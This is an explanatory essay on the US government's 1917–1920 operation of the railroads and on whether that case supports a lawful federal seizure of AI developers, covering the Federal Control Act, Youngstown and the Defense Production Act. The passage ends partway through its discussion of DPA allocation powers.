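# The US government's 1917 takeover of the railroads as a precedent for nationalizing AI developers

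## What federal control of the railroads was

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of nearly all the country's railroads. A new federal agency, the United States Railroad Administration (USRA), ran them until March 1, 1920, when they were returned to their owners. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the takeover because it remains the largest case of the US government operating a private industry, and because some of them want the government to take over the companies that train the most capable AI models. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) calls for turning both companies into government agencies. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) includes the railroad takeover in a series of precedents that starts with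 the First Bank of the United States in 1791. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a review of past nationalizations among the open research questions about a government-run AI project.

Strictly, "nationalization" means that a government takes ownership of a business, but people in these arguments also use the word when a government takes over only its operation. Wilson took over only the operation of the railroads, so the terms of the takeover matter to anyone who cites it as a precedent.

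### The crisis of 1917

In 1917 some 441 private corporations owned the American rail network of about 260,000 miles. Since 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads, had been able to cap passenger fares and freight rates. When wages and prices rose, the companies needed the ICC's permission to charge more, and it granted only some increases. The railroads had also laid more track than the traffic could support. By late 1915 a sixth of the country's mileage belonged to companies in receivership, a form of bankruptcy in which a court-appointed manager keeps the business running.

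In 1916 the railroad unions threatened a national strike, and Congress averted it by passing the Adamson Act, which raised labor costs by making eight hours the standard working day. The Supreme Court upheld the act in March 1917. Hanna argues in *History of Nationalization in the US* that the ruling deepened the companies' financial trouble because their profits depended on low wages.

War traffic made this worse. European governments had ordered about $3 billion of munitions from American factories, and most of it left through a few Atlantic ports whose terminals could not handle the volume. German submarines were sinking the ships needed to carry the munitions, so loaded freight cars sat at the ports, in effect serving as warehouses, while inland shippers ran short of cars. From April 1917 the railroads also had to move soldiers to training camps and then to the coast.

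Government departments made the jam worse because each wanted its own shipments to go first. Officials marked priority freight with placards, and Railway Age's review of *The Great Railroad War*, a history of wartime operations, reports that as much as 85 percent of freight in some regions had priority status. Giving one shipment priority speeds it up only by delaying others, and in those regions there was little other freight to delay.

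In April 1917 the railroads tried to sort this out themselves. Their trade association authorized the Railroads' War Board, a committee of five executives under Fairfax Harrison, president of the Southern Railway, to coordinate the competing lines by voluntary agreement. Part of the difficulty was money. If a shipper had booked a trainload of coal with company B but company A's track was the fastest route, diverting the coal would help the war effort but cost B the revenue. Railroads had an old remedy called pooling, in which competitors combined their traffic or revenue and divided it by agreed shares. But they had also used pools to keep rates high, and Congress had banned pooling in 1887. The War Board asked Attorney General Thomas Gregory to promise not to prosecute. According to Railway Age, he answered that he would uphold the law as long as it stood. Some companies, according to Hanna,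 refused to work with the board at all.

By December the ICC had given Congress two choices: remove the legal barriers that kept the companies from unifying their operations, or have the president operate the lines as one system. Many railroad managers had by then come to favor the second, and Railway Age describes them and the War Board appealing to the government to run the railroads.

In a statement issued with the takeover order, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), Wilson praised the railroad executives' zeal and ability but said their authority was too limited. He wrote that unified operation shifted earnings from one company to another, and that the executives' committee had no power to rearrange charges or compensate the companies that lost out. Several lines had already suffered from following its orders. He also wanted railroad and Treasury borrowing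 under common direction, because both were borrowing heavily and might otherwise interfere with each other.

### The seizure and the law that followed it

Congress had given the president the necessary power sixteen months earlier, in a clause of the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916. The clause allowed the president, in time of war and through the secretary of war, to "take possession and assume control of any system ...". He could use them for troops and war material, excluding other traffic if necessary, and for other purposes connected with the emergency. The clause set no payment for the owners and no date for returning the property.

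Wilson (1917) used this power in a proclamation dated December 26. It took effect at noon on December 28, although for accounting purposes federal control began at midnight on December 31. He took over the steam and electric railroads, along with the coastal and inland shipping lines that belonged to their systems. He also took over the terminals, sleeping cars, private freight cars, grain elevators, warehouses, and telegraph and telephone lines that the railroads used. He left out street railways and interurbans, the electric lines between neighboring towns.

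Wilson appointed William G. McAdoo, his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, as Director General of Railroads. He directed the companies' boards, officers and employees to carry on their ordinary business under their own names until McAdoo ordered otherwise. Federal and state regulations also stayed in force unless McAdoo ordered otherwise. His orders had "paramount authority", so he could override a company's decision or a regulator's rule whenever he chose.

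Payment took longer to settle. In December Wilson had promised the owners a guaranteed income, but he needed Congress to supply the money. On January 4, 1918, he appeared before both houses to ask for the guarantee and for $500 million, according to the newspaper report *President Outlines Views in Address*. *Government Will Furnish Equipment* (1917), a report printed the day after the proclamation, stated that any railroad could invoke its constitutional right and refuse the proposed basis of payment, in which case an arbitrating body would decide. That right comes from the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

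The Federal Control Act (US Congress, 1918), which became law on March 21, 1918, almost twelve weeks after the seizure, set the terms of federal control. It allowed the president to guarantee each railroad an annual payment based on its past earnings. It also set up a $500 million revolving fund to cover the expenses of federal control, payments to owners where necessary, and new terminals, locomotives and cars. Any operating income from the railroads went into the fund, and deficits came out of it.

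Congress also limited federal control to the war and a reasonable period afterward, which could last no more than one year and nine months after the president proclaimed that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged. The president could return the whole system sooner if he thought it necessary or desirable. In the act's last section, Congress declared the law an emergency measure and said it was not meant to settle future policy on the ownership, control or regulation of railroads.

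### Possession, ownership and regulation

The 1918 act defined federal control as the "possession, use, control, and operation" of the railroads, which did not include ownership. Shareholders kept their shares, and the companies remained legal persons responsible for their own debts. The companies could keep paying dividends at their regular prewar rate, but they needed the president's approval to pay more or to issue new stock or bonds. Congress required every agreement with a railroad to provide for returning the property in substantially as good repair, and with substantially as complete equipment, as when the government took it.

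The nearest everyday comparison to federal control is probably a compulsory lease. The government held the property, decided how to use it, collected the revenue and paid rent. The president could also order a railroad to extend a line or buy cars, advance the money from the revolving fund, and charge the advance to the company with interest. The company earned an additional return on approved improvements that it had paid for, and it could claim for losses that the ordered work caused.

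Federal control went much further than regulation. Before the takeover, the ICC could cap a railroad's rates, but the company chose which trains to run and took the profit or loss. Under federal control, the director general chose the trains and the Treasury took the profit or loss. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (2021) describes Wilson as having "nationalized" the system, which is accurate only in the loose sense of the word.

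Regulators also lost some of their power. Congress let the president put new rates into effect by filing them with the ICC, which could no longer suspend them while it investigated. The commission could still hold a hearing if someone complained, but it had to consider that the railroads were now running as one system and not in competition. States kept their powers of taxation and ordinary police regulation, except where these affected troops, war materials, government supplies or the issue of stocks and bonds. Passengers and shippers could still sue a railroad, and the company could not argue in its defense that it had become an arm of the government, but winning plaintiffs could not have railroad property seized to satisfy a judgment.

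The 1918 act kept the railroads subject to existing law, including antitrust law and the ban on pooling, except where that law conflicted with the act or with an order of the president. Congress allowed pending antitrust cases to go forward but let judges delay enforcement at the government's request. In practice, the director general could order the lines to share traffic despite the ban on pooling. This relief from antitrust law came with federal control and was not a general repeal. Martorelli (2024), in *When the Government Took Over the Railroads*, writes that the act suspended all antitrust and anti-pooling laws, but the text of the act contains no such suspension.

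### The standard return

The yearly rent for each railroad, called the standard return, equaled the railroad's average annual operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917. Operating income here means revenue minus running costs and ordinary taxes, before bond interest.

Take an invented railroad that earned $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in those three years:

(10 + 12 + 14) ÷ 3 = 12

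The government owes this company $12 million for each year of federal control, whatever the trains bring in. If the line earns only $7 million in 1918, the company still receives $12 million and the Treasury bears the missing $5 million. If the line earns $15 million, the company again receives $12 million and the government keeps the other $3 million. The owners have exchanged an uncertain income for a fixed one, and the whole risk of higher wages, dearer coal or thinner traffic has passed to the public. (Across the system as a whole, the Treasury lost money on the exchange.)

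The company had to pay its bondholders and wartime federal taxes out of the $12 million, so not all of it was profit for shareholders. Congress expressly charged those taxes to the owners. Averaging also put growing businesses at a disadvantage. The invented railroad earned $14 million in its last year before the cutoff, $2 million more than its standard return. If a company had been in receivership, or had recently spent heavily on improvements that its income did not yet reflect, Congress allowed the president to find the formula plainly inequitable and agree on a different sum.

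For the other railroads, the president could agree to pay no more than the average income, and the ICC's certificate of that average was conclusive for this purpose. A company that thought its property was worth more could decline to sign. The president could then pay it up to 90 percent of the estimated compensation during the dispute. Three referees appointed by the ICC would hear the claim and report a figure. If the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government, where the referees' report counted as sufficient evidence of the amount unless someone rebutted it. The government owed 6 percent interest on any shortfall, and the company owed the same rate on any overpayment.

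Railroad owners could accept the compensation formula or go to court. The formula appealed to most of them because it spared them the uncertainty of both the war and a lawsuit.

### How the Railroad Administration ran the lines

McAdoo ran the railroads from Washington through general orders and circulars. The United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919) collects those issued through the end of 1918. McAdoo at first divided the country into three regions, East, South and West, each under a regional director with district directors below. According to Martorelli, McAdoo drew his directors and supervisors from the railroads' own experienced managers and told them to set aside loyalty to their companies and work for the national system.

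The headquarters had a similar mix. Walker D. Hines, a railroad executive, served as assistant director general. Edward Chambers came from the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway to run the traffic division, and Charles Prouty, a former chairman of the ICC, took charge of public service and accounting. In May 1918 McAdoo tightened the chain of command by naming a federal manager for each major line. The manager was often a senior officer of the same company, but now answered to the regional director instead of the board. McAdoo resigned after the armistice of November 1918, and Hines succeeded him for the rest of federal control.

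The War Board had been unable to settle who should pay when traffic moved to a rival's track. Putting all the lines under one authority mostly removed this problem, because the owners received the same standard return wherever the freight went. McAdoo pooled locomotives, cars, terminals, port facilities and repair shops. Around Chicago and New York, where congestion was worst, he allowed every railroad serving the city to use all the lines entering it and gave them equal access to the terminals. He cut more than 250 passenger trains from eastern schedules to make room for freight and introduced uniform ticketing, while extra fares discouraged travelers from using sleeping cars. Coal trains got priority because locomotives were short of fuel, and empty boxcars went to the wheat-growing states to collect grain for the European allies.

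The USRA also bought equipment. Railroads had long ordered locomotives and cars to their own specifications, which made it hard to repair a car on another company's line. The agency's engineers drew up a small set of standard designs, and the agency ordered about 1,930 locomotives and 100,000 freight cars built to them, for about $380 million. Until the new locomotives were ready, it used what builders had on hand, including engines that American factories had made for imperial Russia and could not deliver after the revolution.

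### The return to private owners

In December 1918, after the fighting ended, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, to January 1924. He argued that the 21 months the act allowed were too short to plan and carry out improvements, and too unsettled to give unified operation a fair trial in peacetime. If Congress refused, he preferred to return the railroads early. Congress did not grant the extension.

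Others wanted the government to keep the railroads permanently. At hearings on the *Extension of Government Control of Railroads*, the president of a league that favored public ownership of natural monopolies testified that before the war there had been some room for doubt about taking over the railroads, but that events since then had shifted the burden of proof to opponents.

The railroad unions had the most developed plan. Glenn Plumb, a lawyer who represented them, proposed in 1919 that the government buy out the shareholders with public bonds and lease the system to a new corporation to run it. The managers, the employees and the president, acting for the public, would each choose five of its fifteen directors. After expenses and interest, half of any surplus would go to the government and half to the workforce. If the government's share grew large enough, the corporation would have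 to lower its rates. The Plumb Plan would have ended private ownership, which the 1918 act had avoided doing, but it would not have put a government department in charge of day-to-day management. Neither Wilson nor the wider public took it up, and Congress did not adopt it.

The 1918 act allowed the president to return the railroads whenever he liked, and in December 1919 Wilson announced that he would do so on March 1, 1920. But he could not decide alone how the companies would fare afterward, when the guaranteed rent stopped and they had to live on their own earnings, at the wages and rates that federal control had left them. The National Constitution Center attributes the legislation that followed to the Senate's failure to ratify a peace treaty. Without ratification, the 21-month period for returning the railroads never began, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the president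 could return them without waiting for the deadline.

Congress dealt with this in the Transportation Act of 1920, also called the Esch-Cummins Act, which Wilson signed on February 28, two days before federal control ended. To ease the move from a fixed rent to market income, the government guaranteed companies that accepted the offer an income based on the standard return for the first six months. After that, the ICC was to set rates that would let the railroads as a group, though not necessarily each company, earn a fair return on the value of their property. Congress set the target at 5.5 percent for the first two years, and the commission could add half a percentage point for improvements. A railroad that earned more than 6 percent had to put half the excess into its own reserve and pay the other half to the ICC, for a fund to help the industry.

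The commission had far more power after the war than before it. It could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and its approval was required for mergers, new securities and the abandonment of lines. Congress also told it to draw up a plan for combining the railroads into a limited number of large systems, although an earlier Congress had outlawed pooling. To handle labor disputes, the act created the Railroad Labor Board, with three members each for the companies, the workers and the public. The board could rule on wages and working conditions but had no effective way to enforce its rulings, and Congress abolished it in 1926.

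## What federal control achieved and cost, and how historians judge it

A claim that federal control worked can mean that the government moved the war's freight, used trains and workers efficiently, charged a fair price, or returned the railroads in good condition. There is good evidence that it moved the freight. The evidence on the other three points is mixed, and most of the argument since 1920 has been about them.

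Many of the figures below come from *Railroads and Government* (1922) by the Princeton economist Frank Dixon, who drew on the USRA's own reports and on studies by the railroads' research bureau. Some of the 1919 figures are estimates. A ton-mile is one ton carried one mile.

| | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight, in ton-miles (1916 = 100) | 100 | 108.3 | 111.2 | 100.2 |
| Passenger travel, in passenger-miles (1916 = 100) | 100 | 113.8 | 122.9 | 133.6 |
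| Hours worked by employees (1916 = 100) | 100 | 104.2 | 108.7 | 98.8 |
| Average load per car, in tons | – | 27.0 | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Average miles per car per day | – | 26.1 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Freight receipts per ton-mile, in cents | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.849 | 0.973 |
| Wholesale prices (1913 = 100) | 124 | 176 | 196 | 212 |

### Moving the war's freight

During 1917 the shortage of freight cars passed 100,000. Cunningham (1929) writes in *Transportation* that the USRA relieved the congestion within a few months and that the railroads produced more transportation in 1918 than in any earlier year. Freight grew by only 2.7 percent in 1918, compared with 8.3 percent in 1917 under private operation. By December 1917 the private lines had also moved nearly 1.9 million troops without seriously disrupting their passenger schedules. They failed in the East, on the routes to the Atlantic ports, but there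 was no congestion west of Chicago.

Dixon gives most of the credit for clearing the ports to a permit system. Exporters were usually paid as soon as their goods were on a freight car, so they had no reason to hold a shipment back until a ship was ready. When a terminal filled up, the railroads' only remedy was to refuse more freight, called an embargo, which just pushed the jam back along the line. Under the new system, a railroad could not accept a shipment without a permit from a central bureau. The bureau issued one only if the receiver could unload the car without delay and, for exports, if a ship was available. Shippers disliked the permits, which they regarded as embargoes under another name.

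The weather makes it harder to say how much the USRA contributed. The takeover came during an exceptionally severe winter that had blocked the port terminals, and spring would have brought some relief under any management. *Until It's Over, Over There* (Rockoff 2004), an economic history of the American war effort, shows that industrial production dropped sharply in January 1918, probably because coal and other raw materials were stuck on the railroads, and returned to its earlier level once the jam cleared. Rockoff finds no evidence that the wartime control agencies then did much to increase the flow of materials. On his account, the takeover helped end a stoppage, which mattered a good deal in wartime, but did not increase what American factories could produce.

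### Efficiency

Cars carried heavier loads in 1918 but covered less distance each day. Multiplying load by daily distance gives a rough measure of a car's daily work, though it ignores changes in the number of cars running empty. By this measure, daily work rose 3 percent, from about 705 ton-miles in 1917 to 725 in 1918, then fell 11 percent to 642 in 1919. Dixon attributes the heavier loads to a campaign the private War Board began in 1917, urging shippers to fill cars to 10 percent above their marked capacity. The slump in freight after the armistice contributed to the 1919 decline.

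Hours worked rose by 4 percent in 1918, faster than freight but more slowly than passenger travel. By 1919 they were 5 percent below their 1917 level, although employment had grown from 1.72 million to 1.89 million. The eight-hour day had cut the average employee's hours from 261 a month to 226, so the railroads needed more people to do the same work. Critics accused the USRA of employing several hundred thousand unnecessary workers, but Dixon calls the accusation baseless.

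McAdoo had promised large savings from running the lines as one system. The biggest came from cutting passenger service by about 67 million train-miles a year, roughly a tenth of the national total. Some regional directors valued the saving at a dollar a mile, which ignored the inconvenience to passengers. McAdoo also advertised $4.6 million saved on executives' salaries, but this was less than a tenth of 1 percent of operating expenses, and most of the executives he removed stayed on their own companies' payrolls. Sending freight by the shortest route cut car mileage by a fraction of 1 percent, and in the East it clogged the direct lines until managers had to move traffic back to longer routes.

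Some of the waste came from federal control being temporary. The USRA had to keep two sets of books, one for the national system and one that preserved each company's accounts for when it got its property back. After the armistice, shippers demanded their old privileges, the most capable executives returned to their companies, and most of the joint operations ended during 1919. The USRA never had a chance to show how much a unified system could save in peacetime.

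### What the public paid

On May 25, 1918, McAdoo announced a 25 percent rise in freight rates and a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile, both effective in June. He held no public hearings. Many freight rates rose by more than 25 percent because he also changed minimum charges.

Wages had gone up earlier. The first general award, which McAdoo approved on the advice of a wage commission, was backdated to January 1. It favored the lowest paid. A worwho had earned about $50 a month at the end of 1915 got 43 percent more, while one just under the $250 limit got a dollar more. Later awards brought the total increase to an estimated $965 million a year by early 1920. According to Hines, McAdoo's successor, hourly pay had slightly more than doubled, a smaller increase than many other industries had given.

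The railroads therefore paid higher wages for almost six months before they could charge higher rates. Hines calculated that if the June rate increases had started in January, the railroads would have earned the full standard return, the rent the government owed the owners, until October 1919. Dixon accepts this explanation for 1918, when earnings fell more than $200 million short. In 1919 the shortfall was nearly $400 million. Hines blamed the postwar slump and the steel and coal strikes, but he had also chosen not to raise rates again. He argued that another increase would disturb business and give merchants an excuse to raise prices. He also argued that the companies would need a large increase anyway when they got the railroads back, and they received one in August 1920.

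Defenders of the USRA correctly point out that rates lagged behind prices, but most of the lag developed before the takeover. Between 1913 and 1917, wholesale prices rose by 76 percent while the average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile barely changed. From 1917 to 1919, the charge rose by 36 percent and wholesale prices by 20 percent. Federal control narrowed the gap a little, but rail freight in 1919 was still about a third cheaper relative to other goods than it had been before the war.

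Taxpayers covered the difference. Estimates of how much they paid vary because each one covers different things:

| Estimate | Loss to the Treasury | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Hines, April 1920 | $0.90 billion | Operating deficits after rent, replacement of materials, interest and administration |
| Director General Davis, May 1921 | Over $1.2 billion | The above, plus payments to small railroads, damage claims and an allowance for neglected upkeep |
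| Dixon, 1922 | At least $1.85 billion | The above, plus the income guaranteed to owners for six months after the return |

None of these figures includes the roughly $950 million the government held in loans to the railroads and in railroad securities, because it expected to get that money back.

The loss is a poor measure of waste because it depended on how much rent the government paid the owners. The rent was about $945 million a year, or about $2 billion over the 26 months, and earnings from running the trains covered more than half of it. A lower rent would have reduced the loss without improving the service. Many people at the time thought the rent extravagant. Dixon thinks it was fair, because the three years used to set it included both a very poor year, 1915, and the best in railroad history, 1916. The British government had guaranteed its railways their income for the last full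 year before it took over, and the same rule would have given the American owners almost exactly the same rent.

When the economist John Maurice Clark estimated the cost of the war in 1931, he subtracted $1.2 billion of railroad deficits from the total. Rockoff explains that Clark regarded this sum as a transfer from taxpayers to shippers, who had paid less than the service cost. Charging too little for freight had not used up $1.2 billion of the country's labor and materials. The low price could still be unfair, because the people who paid the taxes were not necessarily the people who gained from cheap freight.

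### The condition of the railroads in 1920

Nobody could properly check whether the government had kept its promise to return the property in good repair, because nobody had surveyed the tracks or counted the materials when federal control began. The USRA compared its spending on upkeep with the prewar average, adjusted for higher prices and wages. The companies wanted to compare the physical results instead, because they believed that a day's maintenance work achieved less in 1919 than in 1916. In a related case in August 1921, the ICC favored comparing spending.

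The companies' claims for neglected upkeep looked likely to reach $700 million to $800 million. By July 1921 the government had settled $226 million of them for $68 million, about 30 cents on the dollar, which suggests that the companies had asked for more than they expected to get. Hines held that overspending on some lines outweighed neglect on others. Dixon reports that independent experts disagreed with him about the track and found that rails, ties and ballast had deteriorated. The freight cars were also in poor condition, though the locomotives were in good order.

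The cars were also in the wrong places. Normally, about half of a railroad's cars are on its own tracks. A year of pooling had reduced the share to about a quarter, leaving eastern coal cars in the West and western boxcars in the East. Hines ordered the cars returned to their owners' tracks three months before the handover, but by the end of 1920 the share had recovered only to a third. Cunningham describes 1920 as a year of heavy traffic, car shortages and serious delays. The private companies ran the railroads for ten months of that year, but with a fleet that federal control had scattered.

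The railroads received about $1.2 billion of new track, buildings and equipment during federal control. The government advanced most of the money, and the companies later bore nearly all the cost. They fought hardest over the standard freight cars, which the USRA had ordered at wartime prices and assigned to companies that often said they did not need or could not use them. Cunningham notes that the government based most of this spending on wartime needs, with little regard for what each company would want in peacetime.

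In January 1919 the USRA asked Congress for $750 million, but a Senate filibuster blocked the request. Until the money arrived in July, the agency delayed paying its bills and gave railroads $193 million in certificates of debt, which they used as security for loans. The USRA started almost no new improvements.

### Could private railroads have done as well?

In his final report, Hines wrote that federal control had provided a wartime service that the country could not have had otherwise, and that it had cost considerably less than private control would have. He knew the railroads as both a company executive and director general, but he was judging his own work. William Cunningham, who judged federal control more gently than most, was not a complete outsider either, because he had developed the USRA's system of operating statistics.

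Dixon had less at stake, and he largely agrees with Hines. He considers 1918 a success and 1919 an unhappy year of waiting for Congress. He thinks it is idle to ask whether private operation would have been cheaper, because he believes it had become impossible. The railroads could not borrow at bearable rates while the Treasury was asking every investor to buy war bonds. They also faced demands for wage increases of about 40 percent, and regulators would have been slow to let them recover the cost from shippers.

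Yet Dixon's own account leaves more room for an alternative to federal control than this verdict suggests. He thinks the railroads might have handled the traffic fairly well with some encouragement, and he sees no reason why Congress could not have suspended the antitrust laws for them. Instead, the Justice Department spent 1917 making inquiries about their agreements. The War Board ordered the eastern lines to pool all their facilities only on November 24, about a month before Wilson took over, which was too short a trial to prove anything. Dixon nevertheless reads the delay as proof that private managers were incapable of real cooperation, though they had good reason to fear prosecution if they cooperated sooner.

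No one can now tell how much of the improvement came from government operation itself, because Wilson's takeover changed several things at once. It put the lines under a single command, freed them from the pooling ban, gave them access to government credit and let their managers raise rates without waiting for the ICC. Congress could have granted the last three to private companies.

The historian Albro Martin blames prewar rate regulation for the crisis. The title of Carson's *Throttling the Railroads* (1970) shows a similar hostility to regulation, and the book treats 1887 to 1920 as one stage of federal intervention. Cunningham provides some evidence for this view. The railroads' net operating income fell from $805 million in 1910 to $679 million in 1915, and most companies stopped building ahead of demand. He attributes the decline mainly to rising costs and the ICC's reluctance to allow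 higher rates.

In 1916 the railroads' income jumped to $1,058 million, a return of more than 6 percent on investment, because war orders filled trains that had been running below capacity. Even then they struggled to raise capital, since investors could earn more in industry. Regulation helps explain why the system had so little slack in 1917, but not the overused priority tags or the shortage of ships, which would have hurt a richer railroad industry too.

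K. Austin Kerr, another historian, presents the politics of these years as a contest between shippers, owners and unions. The record fits this account well, because the three groups benefited unequally. Owners got a secure income, while shippers got cheap freight but lost the right to choose their routes and to have the ICC suspend a rate increase before it took effect. After the war, shippers persuaded Congress to pass a bill restoring the ICC's power, but Wilson vetoed it because it would also have let states block rate increases within their borders.

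The unions gained most from federal control. McAdoo put the head of the firemen's union in charge of labor relations, extended the eight-hour day to all railroad work and banned discrimination against union members. Boards with equal numbers of managers and union men settled thousands of disputes over existing contracts, nearly always by agreement. Dixon judges that organized railroad labor advanced further in 26 months than in its whole earlier history. He also thinks that national work rules, most of them signed after Wilson announced the railroads' return to private control, made the companies' recovery harder.

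In a brief, more recent assessment, Martorelli calls federal control reasonably successful but controversial, and points out that the government did not repeat it when the United States entered the Second World War.

### After 1920

The economic historian Robert Higgs uses the First World War as part of his argument that government grows by a "ratchet." As the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, summarizes his *Crisis and Leviathan*, each national crisis weakens the barriers to government power, and some of the added power remains after the crisis ends. The railroads look like a counterexample, since the government gave them back within sixteen months of the armistice. Rockoff finds that the war left few lasting agencies and little new civilian spending. He still accepts part of Higgs's case. The apparent success of wartime controls persuaded many people that central direction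 worked, and officials revived wartime models during the Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent public money to struggling businesses, copied a wartime lender that had helped keep the railroads afloat in 1919.

The government stopped operating the railroads, but the 1920 act left it with much wider powers to regulate them than it had held in 1916. Dixon describes a public that was ready to accept much stricter regulation because it had turned against government operation. The war was not the only cause, since reformers had wanted many of these powers for years and the upheaval gave them an opportunity.

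Labor relations deteriorated almost at once. In August 1919, Wilson had asked railroad workers to hold off on wage demands until the cost of living fell. It did not fall, and early in 1920 he told them to wait until the railroads returned to private control. Unauthorized strikes broke out before the new Railroad Labor Board began work. The board raised wages in 1920 and cut them in 1921 as prices dropped, while the companies attacked the national work rules they had inherited from the USRA. In July 1922, after another round of wage cuts, hundreds of thousands of shopmen, who repaired locomotives and cars, went on strike. The Harding administration obtained a sweeping court injunction against them in September, and the strike collapsed.

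Public ownership never came close to adoption. McAdoo's proposed five-year extension would have offered a fair test of unified operation, but Dixon thinks it would have led to permanent nationalization, because by 1924 the companies would have owed the government more than they could repay and their separate organizations would have weakened. The public was tired of wartime restrictions and opposed it. The unions still officially supported the Plumb Plan in 1922, although Dixon noticed that it sometimes embarrassed their leaders when they bargained with the companies.

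## Whether the takeover shows that the government could lawfully seize an AI developer

### How the AI debate uses the railroad case

Writers on AI usually mention the railroad takeover only in passing. The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (April 2026) reportedly names it as a precedent for emergency action, along with the 2008 takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though the article considers full seizure of the AI companies very unlikely. Tyler Cosgrove's survey, which TBPN Digest summarizes, gives it a single clause. Cosgrove sorts past cases by how much control the government took, from a minority stake to complete operation, and by whether it acted for economic or national security reasons. An 1862 law let the president seize railroads and telegraph lines when public safety required it, and Cosgrove sees the same logic in the First World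 War. The 1917 takeover would fall near the same point on his scale as a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for a government AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Others cite related precedents. An article in Fortune (2026) on public ownership of AI notes that Wilson also took over the telephone and telegraph lines. Schneier on Security cites space and telecommunications. Brookings compares federal support for AI data centers with the public subsidies that helped build the transcontinental railroad in the nineteenth century. Those subsidies involved no seizure.

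No one seems to have published a full argument that the 1917 case shows the government could lawfully seize an AI developer. The implied argument is roughly that the government lawfully took over a vital private industry in an emergency, that frontier AI is such an industry, and that the government could therefore lawfully take over its developers.

The railroad takeover was lawful because Congress had authorized it and the owners were entitled to payment. In *Northern Pacific Railway v. North Dakota* (1919), the state objected to federal rates on journeys within its borders, and the Supreme Court sided with the federal government, treating the takeover as a valid use of the war power. Showing that AI is as vital as the railroads were, or that the emergency is as grave, would not establish that Congress had authorized the seizure of an AI developer or that its owners were entitled to payment.

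### Authority to seize

The 1916 clause that Wilson used applied "in time of war" to systems of transportation. An AI developer is not a system of transportation, and arguing that it transports data would probably not bring it under the clause. In December 1917 Wilson took only the telephone and telegraph lines that the railroads used. When he took over the commercial networks in 1918, he relied on a separate resolution of Congress, even though the country was at war and the 1916 clause was still in force.

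Hanna, writing for the Democracy Collaborative, suggests that the railroad takeover was probably also legal under the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that covers trade between the states. That clause gives power to Congress, so it might support a new law for seizing AI developers, but it would not authorize a president to seize them without one.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the order amounted to making law, which is the job of Congress.

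Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against what Congress wants. Wilson had authorization. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least sixteen times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits, and concluded that Congress knew how to grant the power and had not granted it here.

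A future president could still argue for seizing an AI developer without a statute. Several of the six justices in the majority relied on what Congress had already decided and did not rule out every such seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought a president might have this power in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for dealing with it. A government lawyer could say that Congress never considered a dangerous AI model and so never refused the power to seize one.

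The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law for directing private industry in the name of national defense, originally included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the act's controls on wages, prices and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could read the expiry as a refusal to authorize seizures, though letting a power lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting a proposal down.

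Black's opinion also mentioned the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allowed the president to take over a plant if its owner refused to fill a military order for goods that Congress had authorized for the armed forces. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of either law. A clause like this would probably suit the seizure of an AI developer better than the railroad statute does, because it applies when an owner refuses an order, whatever the industry. But it covers "articles or materials" from plants and mines, so a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts.

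The railroad case is good evidence that Congress can authorize the seizure of an industry, but it provides very little support for a president acting alone. The 1916 clause was a short passage in an army spending bill, passed before the country entered the war. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who used to work at a frontier AI developer, leaves the legal analysis aside and assumes that a government with enough at stake can change the rules. That assumption is fair if "the government" includes Congress. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, although the article treats the phrase as contingency planning.

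### What the Defense Production Act allows

In practice the argument has been about the DPA. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not agree by that Friday.

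*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the part of the act that Hegseth was probably relying on. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's, so an AI company would have to serve the government's requests first, with the same product that other customers get. Agencies use this power routinely, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.

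The other power goes much further. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has found that the government has barely used the allocation power since Korea, so there is little evidence of how far it reaches.

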